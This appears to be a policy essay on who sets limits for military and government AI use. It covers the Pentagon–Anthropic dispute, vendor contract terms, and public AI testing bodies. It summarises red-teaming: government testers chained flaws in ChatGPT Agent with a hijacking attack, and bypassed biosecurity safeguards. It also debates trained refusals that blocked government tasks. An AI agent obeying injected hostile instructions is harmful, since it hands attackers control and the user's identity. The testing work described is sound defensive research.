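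The procedure was also poor. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon relied on Michael's. The law required officials to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contained only a statement that none were reasonably available. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

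The appeals court's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found a risk that did not depend on a backdoor. They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. They also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

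The two courts gave very different weight to some of the same events. One example of a refusal came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin noted that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice. Michael said the overseas disagreement began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked another vendor a question. Before the government acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

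The majority's reasoning has a gap, at least as a justification for the contract term the Pentagon wanted, because trained refusals are separate from usage policies. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" on 27 February, its models would have had the same training the next day. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. But Anthropic had said which lawful uses it opposed, and the Pentagon could reasonably wonder whether a future model would be trained to refuse them.

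Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates. She had raised the point at the hearing in May. Law & Crime reports that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and asked Anthropic's own lawyer whether there was some evidence that the company was a bad actor. On this view, words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" guide how to read the whole definition, so "otherwise manipulate" cannot cover a safety restriction that a company has openly announced.

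On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of a bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

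Until then, the 2018 act still keeps Anthropic's Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, despite Lin's ruling. The law firm A&O Shearman says a section 4713 designation reaches further than one under section 3252, covering Pentagon purchases of software and services with embedded information technology.

Neither court held that the Pentagon must accept a vendor's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The courts disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, and this greatly affects who sets the permitted uses in practice. A vendor that risks losing one contract can afford to argue over a clause, but Anthropic estimated that the combined measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, a risk few companies could take. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their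 members feared similar treatment.

### What other vendors' terms do

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had "never raised" the same concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken the business, so the remark is weak evidence about the safeguards.

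OpenAI's published terms are more informative. They allow all lawful purposes, but bar its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's similar prohibition, which would stay the same whatever the Pentagon decided, this limit gets weaker or stronger when officials revise Pentagon policy. If they stopped requiring human control for some type of weapon, and no law or regulation required it, the clause would no longer cover that weapon, even though OpenAI had not agreed to any change.

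A restriction can therefore look like the vendor's own while mostly repeating the government's rules. Who can enforce it also depends on the form it takes:

| Form of limit | Whose limit is it? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term stricter than the law, such as Anthropic's two prohibitions | The vendor's | The vendor, through a contract claim, if it finds out about the use |
| Contract term that repeats law or Pentagon policy | The government's | Officials, inspectors and sometimes courts; the vendor may also have a contract claim |
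| Refusal trained into the model | The vendor's | Nobody has to, since the model declines the request, though users may find a way round it |
| Safety filter that the vendor operates | Usually the vendor's | The vendor, for as long as it runs the filter |
| "Any lawful use" with no other limit | The government's | Government lawyers first, and a court if someone affected is able to sue |

Repeating the law in a contract may give the vendor grounds to ask questions or withdraw, and it puts officials on notice. But it gives the public little extra protection if the vendor cannot see how the military uses the model. Government lawyers may also interpret "lawful" in secret opinions, and people under covert surveillance rarely know they have something to sue over.

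Much less is known about Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In January Hegseth announced that xAI's chatbot Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones, and Defense One reported that the strategy also included a plan to offer staff both Grok and Google's Gemini at higher security levels. Availability on these networks doesn't show what a vendor's terms are. A company that raised no objection in negotiations may have had no limits, or only limits that the Pentagon did not mind.

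Some of the companies' staff did not share their employers' willingness to sell. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### NSPM-11 and the directive on autonomous weapons

In June 2026 the White House extended the Pentagon's position in NSPM-11, a national security presidential memorandum. The memorandum provides that no company may have the power to block or degrade a system the military depends on.

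How much this requires of vendors depends on what "able" means. If it refers to technical control, Claude Gov arguably already complied, since Anthropic could not reach a model after the Pentagon had installed it. A model on the vendor's own servers would be less likely to comply, because the vendor could cut off access, and so would a safety filter that the vendor operates. A strict technical reading could therefore be harder on a company that accepted "any lawful use" but kept its own filter than on one that prohibited some uses in writing but could not enforce the prohibition.

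"Degrade" is even vaguer. A model that refuses to help select targets has arguably degraded the system around it, even if nobody at the vendor took any action that day. The D.C. Circuit's majority had a similar worry. Taken far enough, the principle would require vendors to remove trained refusals from military models, including some that prevent accidents. An agency would then need its own tests to learn what purpose those refusals had served.

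NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which put the deadline around September. The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive has never banned lethal autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's prohibition was stricter than both the law and the Pentagon's policy.

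Once contracts allow every lawful use, the directive matters far more because it contains many of the remaining rules. The Pentagon can easily revise it without publishing a draft or inviting comments, so outsiders depend on advisory boards and informal contact. Vendors talk to the Pentagon constantly and could comment on a revision as part of ordinary business. Arms control groups and people living where the weapons might be used seldom have that chance, and a 90-day deadline makes it harder for the Pentagon to seek them out.

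### Three answers to the question of who should decide

One argument for leaving the decision to elected government is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but citizens have no vote on a chief executive's list of prohibited uses. Another is that military planners need to know a tool will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful uses of an essential system. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, concluding that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

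This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker one for punishing the company for offering them. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. If so, the government keeps its authority over military decisions once it can buy from someone else.

Vendors can argue that nobody should have to supply a product for a use they consider unsafe or wrong. Developers also run tests that their customers never see, so customers can learn from a refusal what a model cannot do. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy a model that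 doesn't meet its needs.

That answer works best before the customer depends on the product. By February 2026, Claude was part of Pentagon systems and other contractors' products, and the Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to remove it. A vendor that introduced a new prohibition at that stage would have considerable leverage. Anthropic did not do this. Its two limits had applied from the start, and the Pentagon was asking for the change. Amodei also offered repeatedly to help with a move to another supplier. Another vendor might behave differently, which is a reason for agencies to settle permitted uses before they install a product.

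Congress is the third candidate. A statute could require human approval for certain uses of force, or limit what agencies may do with bulk data about Americans, and it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. Legislators would have to debate the rule in public, and a new defence secretary could not cancel it with a memorandum. A strict vendor now risks losing the contract to a more permissive one, but no vendor would lose business by respecting a legal limit that applied to every vendor's product.

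Amodei's own argument about surveillance supports legislation. If the problem is that the law has not kept up with the technology, a company's contract is at best a temporary fix that ends when the customer changes suppliers. Congress is slow, though, and legislators who don't understand the systems will also depend on vendors for information. They could also write "any lawful use" into the statute. Even so, a law passed after open debate would have a better claim to settle the matter than either Amodei's preferences or Hegseth's.

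### Was Anthropic bending the rules too?

Most concern about vendors' influence is that they will weaken criteria. Anthropic wanted stricter criteria, but it was still a private company trying to decide what the military could do with something the public had paid for. Its good intentions do not settle whether that was legitimate. As Stigler argued about industries generally, a company can profit from a strict rule as well as a lax one.

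Anthropic's commercial interest was mixed. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and it stood to lose other defence business too. It told Lin that revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50% to 100% if the measures took effect. More than a hundred business customers asked what the designation meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

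The refusal also brought Anthropic good publicity. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it noted evidence that the company had benefited financially. The passage, reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites Amodei's message to employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that the company's app had reached second place in the App Store. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, so it could have lost customers and staff by abandoning the two limits under pressure.

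None of this shows that Anthropic refused in order to make money. The company had applied the same limits since it began this work, long before anyone could have predicted the publicity. It could hardly have counted on gains that would outweigh a government-wide ban. But the benefits mean its sacrifice was smaller than it first appeared, and they give other vendors a reason to advertise strict policies they cannot enforce.

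The case doesn't fit Carpenter and Moss's standards for capture well. The limits applied only to Anthropic's product and didn't keep rivals out, as OpenAI's quick agreement showed. Anthropic stated its terms openly, and the Pentagon was free to reject them. The company's position would have been much harder to defend if it had lobbied for a rule that only its own models could meet, or had secretly trained Claude to fail at tasks it disliked.

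Anthropic had broad outside support, but that doesn't prove its limits were right. Retired military officers, civil liberties groups, former judges and technology trade associations filed briefs on its side. In October, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those urging the full appeals court to hear the case. People can oppose the government's treatment of Anthropic without agreeing that a vendor should decide when a weapon needs a human operator. The trade associations in particular had their own reasons to worry about a power the Pentagon could use against any contractor.

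The two prohibitions provided weak oversight even while they were in force, because neither Anthropic nor the public could see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an analyst had used the model to sort through Americans' records, the company might never have known.

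## Under what conditions does vendor expertise improve oversight?

Amodei based his warning about autonomous weapons on Anthropic's own tests of Claude. Officials can trust a vendor's warnings and reassurances more if someone outside the company has looked for the same faults with enough access to find them. Governments have arranged such outside checks in several ways, for AI and older technologies, with very different results.

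### What government testers found in OpenAI's products

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed CAISSI, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are public bodies that test the leading companies' models. Both depend on voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements in 2024, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would share major new models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so testers can measure what a model can do, not just how often it refuses.

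The most detailed account of such tests is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user, and in July 2025 its staff found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which feeds an agent hostile instructions. This worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

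UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, model variants with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off its system for banning accounts, which would have kept interrupting the testers. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing product settings, enforcement and the training of some filters. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

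This is a vendor's account of its own cooperation, so it may leave out what went badly. But a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that Anthropic also said government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

UK AISI tested for "biological misuse" as OpenAI's policies defined it, so the government measured the product against the vendor's own criterion. That matters little when both sides want to find security holes, but it would matter much more if the question were how many benefit claimants a chatbot should be allowed to mislead.

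### Tests that nobody has to take or obey

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or fix a fault. A June 2026 presidential order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up another voluntary route for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorise any mandatory licence. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final limit is much closer to what those officials wanted, although the White House may have had its own reasons for shortening the period.

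The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. When the White House finalised the tests in August, an official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

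CAISI has also largely stopped publishing. In a June letter about reports that officials had ordered it to stop, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, demanded an explanation in August. CAISI did publish a joint assessment with UK AISI in July, but it was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. The earlier published evaluations that Budd gave as examples were also of Chinese models, made by DeepSeek. Federal agencies mostly need to know about the American models they buy, and for those they depend heavily on what the developers choose to publish.

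Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But OpenAI described its flaws after fixing them, so delaying publication would often be enough. UK AISI has continued to publish its general findings. The UK government summarised two years of its tests, which found that safeguards were improving but that testers could still bypass them in some way on every system, and that protection varied between companies.

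CAISI's independence is also in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that CAISI could soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope the change will bring it more attention and money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's models in 2026. It also noted that recent OpenAI and Anthropic safety documents credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

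### Rival designers attack each other's ciphers

NIST had made much fuller use of industry expertise in the 1990s, when it needed a new encryption standard for the government. It announced the project in January 1997, then published draft criteria for comment and held a workshop on them before inviting entries that September. Entrants had to publish their complete designs and agree to make them royalty-free worldwide if they won.

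In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard, including entries from IBM, RSA and Deutsche Telekom. The designers were among the people best able to find weaknesses, and each had a reason to look for them in the other entries. A group that included designers of two competing ciphers, Serpent and Twofish, worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's cipher, MAGENTA, at the conference where the company presented it.

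NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and spent another year collecting analysis. In its final report, in October 2000, it explained why it had chosen Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over the entries from IBM and RSA. NIST judged all five finalists secure enough and preferred Rijndael for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. The cipher became the Advanced Encryption Standard in November 2001 and is still used around the world.

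Nearly everyone who gave NIST technical advice on its cipher contest had a stake in the outcome or knew someone who did. The contest still worked because NIST had set the criteria beforehand, kept the final decision and made the evidence public. It also helped that a cipher's design fits in a short document and that other mathematicians can check an attack on it. AI developers, however, keep their models' weights secret, and no proof can settle how much bias is tolerable.

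### Boeing's employees act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used industry expertise in nearly the opposite way. US law lets it delegate parts of its safety certification to a manufacturer's own employees, who act for the FAA while the company pays them. The practice is decades old, and the FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner itself. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who held delegated powers.

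The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House transportation committee's final report, which its Democratic majority released in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result "catastrophic". Some of the Boeing employees with delegated powers knew about this test and did not tell the FAA. The report also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived "undue pressure".

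Boeing's engineers had the knowledge the FAA needed. But they owed their salaries and promotions to the company, their work was mostly out of public view, and no rival had access to it. The FAA had too few people to notice what was missing. Congress did not abolish delegation afterwards, which suggests it saw no practical substitute. A law passed that December required the FAA to approve the individuals manufacturers chose and introduced penalties for interfering with them.

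Some AI procurement rules are closer to delegation than to the cipher contest. OMB lets an agency leave testing to the vendor under close monitoring, and an agency with no specialists could end up in much the same position as the FAA.

### Local governments write their own form

A city has even fewer technical staff than a federal agency, but it can join with other cities. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors had hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, and staff elsewhere had the same complaint. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 and formed what became the GovAI Coalition. By March 2024 it had more than 150 local, county and state members, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

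The GovAI Coalition's two main purchasing documents are a fact sheet and a set of standard contract clauses. Its *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* asks the vendor to list each function of its product, the default settings, the intended domain and the training data, and warns that the coalition may publish the answers. The subjects of the contract clauses include performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits. In its slides, the coalition says the clauses should give agencies "more teeth" on problems specific to AI.

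Agencies control the drafting. According to the City of San José's *Join the Coalition*, government members can sit on the board and chair committees, while academics and non-profit groups can co-chair committees. Vendors still meet the members, for instance when they present demonstrations with agencies that use their products.

Some vendors have filled in the fact sheet, so the form is acceptable to at least part of the market. A count of how many vendors have signed the standard clauses without changes would be much better evidence, but there appears to be no public one. A common form also saves vendors work, which may partly explain its success. Vendors may also be tempted to treat it as an advertisement.

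The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. This would deal with vendors that refuse to answer, but it would do less about those that answer vaguely or wrongly, because someone at the agency would still have to notice the problem.

### Six safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | How it helps | Main cost | How it fails |
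|---|---|---|---|
| In-house technical staff | Officials can recognise a wrong or incomplete explanation | Salaries that compete with industry's | Too few people, or people who leave |
| Disclosure of who proposed which wording | Outsiders can compare requests with results | Record-keeping, and perhaps less candid advice | Vendors make the request by telephone or through a trade group |
| Paid participation for people without a stake | They can afford to stay until the end | Fees, and the work of choosing recipients | Recipients have no vote, or officials choose agreeable ones |
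| Rival vendors checking each other | Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults | Time, and openness about designs | All the rivals want the same weak rule |
| Separating advice from bidding | Advisers cannot win the contract they shaped | Fewer willing advisers or bidders | Advisers profit in some other way |
| Independent tests | Testers find faults that the vendor missed or kept quiet | Staff, computing and access | The vendor limits access, or nobody acts on the results |

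The other safeguards depend largely on in-house staff. NIST's cryptographers could judge whether an attack on a cipher was serious, and CAISI's discovery in ChatGPT Agent required people who understood both ordinary cybersecurity and AI. The think tank IFP estimates the full cost of one technical specialist at CAISI at about $350,000 a year. At that cost, the centre's $10 million annual appropriation would pay for 28 specialists and leave almost nothing for computing.

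CAISI had about $15 million this year, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimated in May that it needed at least $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the White House's AI Action Plan. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Pentagon's responsible AI office is also understaffed.

Money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. It has had no permanent director since July, when Chris Fall resigned after about three months. His predecessor, Collin Burns, lasted four days.

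One of IFP's proposals could also create a new conflict of interest. IFP supports a bill to set up a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for some of NIST's work, including CAISI's fellowships and partnerships. Congress would still have to fund the core work, but if the money from industry grew, the testers would begin to depend on the companies whose models they test.

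### Recording requests and paying other people to make them

Agencies can disclose who asked for which wording with little effort. Outsiders have already used such information, and anyone can trace GSA's definition of "government usage context" to Tillipman because the proposal was public. GSA could have made that tracing unnecessary by publishing a table of requests, decisions and reasons. NIST did something similar when it explained its choice of cipher.

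Such a record would be incomplete. Companies reportedly sought a 14-day limit on the government's access to new models, and the public knows this only because people close to the process described it. A disclosure rule would need to cover meetings, calls and emailed draft text. Officials might then hear less in confidence about product faults, so the rule should probably apply to requests to change criteria but exempt vulnerability reports.

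Disclosure doesn't help people who cannot afford to take part. California's regulation of utilities offers a stronger model than the EU's funding of groups that have no vote on standards. Its regulator can order utilities to pay the reasonable costs of customers' representatives who make a "substantial contribution" to a decision and would otherwise face financial hardship. The utilities recover the money through customers' bills.

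A version for AI contracts could pay a disability group to find out how a benefits chatbot handles questions from blind users and to hire a lawyer to turn the findings into a contract clause. Paying afterward rewards useful work, but a small group may be unable to wait for the money. The regulator also decides what counts as a contribution, which gives groups a reason not to annoy it. There is little evidence on how well the method would work for AI contracts, so it would be sensible to try it on one clause first.

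### Do strict conflict rules drive away the people who know most?

Few people outside the large vendors have trained a leading model. If everyone with a financial interest were excluded from advising, officials might have only independent advisers whose knowledge is out of date. Vendors could also refuse to explain a technical problem if doing so barred them from bidding. These are serious concerns, and US conflict-of-interest law already allows for them with waivers and an exemption for industry representatives.

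There is less evidence that conflict rules keep experts out of government. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) names three barriers to hiring AI specialists: burdensome procedures, low pay, and unattractive jobs with what it calls "DEI-infused processes". Conflict rules are not among them. The institute's remedies include a "Tech Force Reserve" whose members would keep their private-sector careers. This would make recruitment easier by allowing more conflicts of interest.

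CAISI has managed to hire people from vendors. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer attributes Burns's removal as director partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns used to work. Burns could reasonably have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic's models, though this would have been awkward for a director because so few companies make leading models.

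The cipher contest suggests that agencies should consult experts who have a stake in the outcome but make the decisions themselves. The designers could propose, explain and attack ciphers, but NIST chose the winner. The FAA, by contrast, let Boeing employees with a similar conflict of interest approve work on its behalf. An agency could ask vendors which errors their models make and how to measure them, but bar anyone with a stake from setting the threshold or grading the results. Companies would lose very little by giving advice on those terms.

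This would still exclude some useful people from some decisions. A vendor that wrote the complete specification for a purchase could not bid on it, as procurement law already provides. Agencies can reduce the loss by asking several vendors to comment on a draft written by officials, so that vendors can both advise and bid.

When an agency needs someone to evaluate AI systems, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the agencies that sponsor them, so they may find it easier to resist a vendor than to tell the Pentagon that a product it favours has failed.

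### Tests that a buyer can insist on

Scale AI, whose earlier testing framework for the Pentagon left its safeguards unclear, has since built a benchmark with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

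The work was divided more clearly this time. According to Scale's Max Fenkell, the government chose the subject and has to analyse the results and decide what to do about them. Scale has held back the test data, but because Meta owns part of Scale, it would be safer for a government laboratory to keep the questions and run the final tests.

A good benchmark has little effect if nobody has to act on the result. CAISI cannot compel a company to submit a model, but an agency can decline to buy one that CAISI or another independent laboratory has not tested. Washington State similarly required vendors of facial recognition to give outside testers access. A federal contract could require the vendor to submit each major new version for testing, give the agency access to the full results, and set a deadline for repairing serious faults.

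This requirement would cause delays for agencies and perhaps reduce the number of bidders. A small developer might struggle to support testers as OpenAI did, with special versions of its models and weekly meetings. The requirement could therefore favour the largest vendors, unless the government kept the most demanding tests for high-impact uses and paid some of the small companies' costs.
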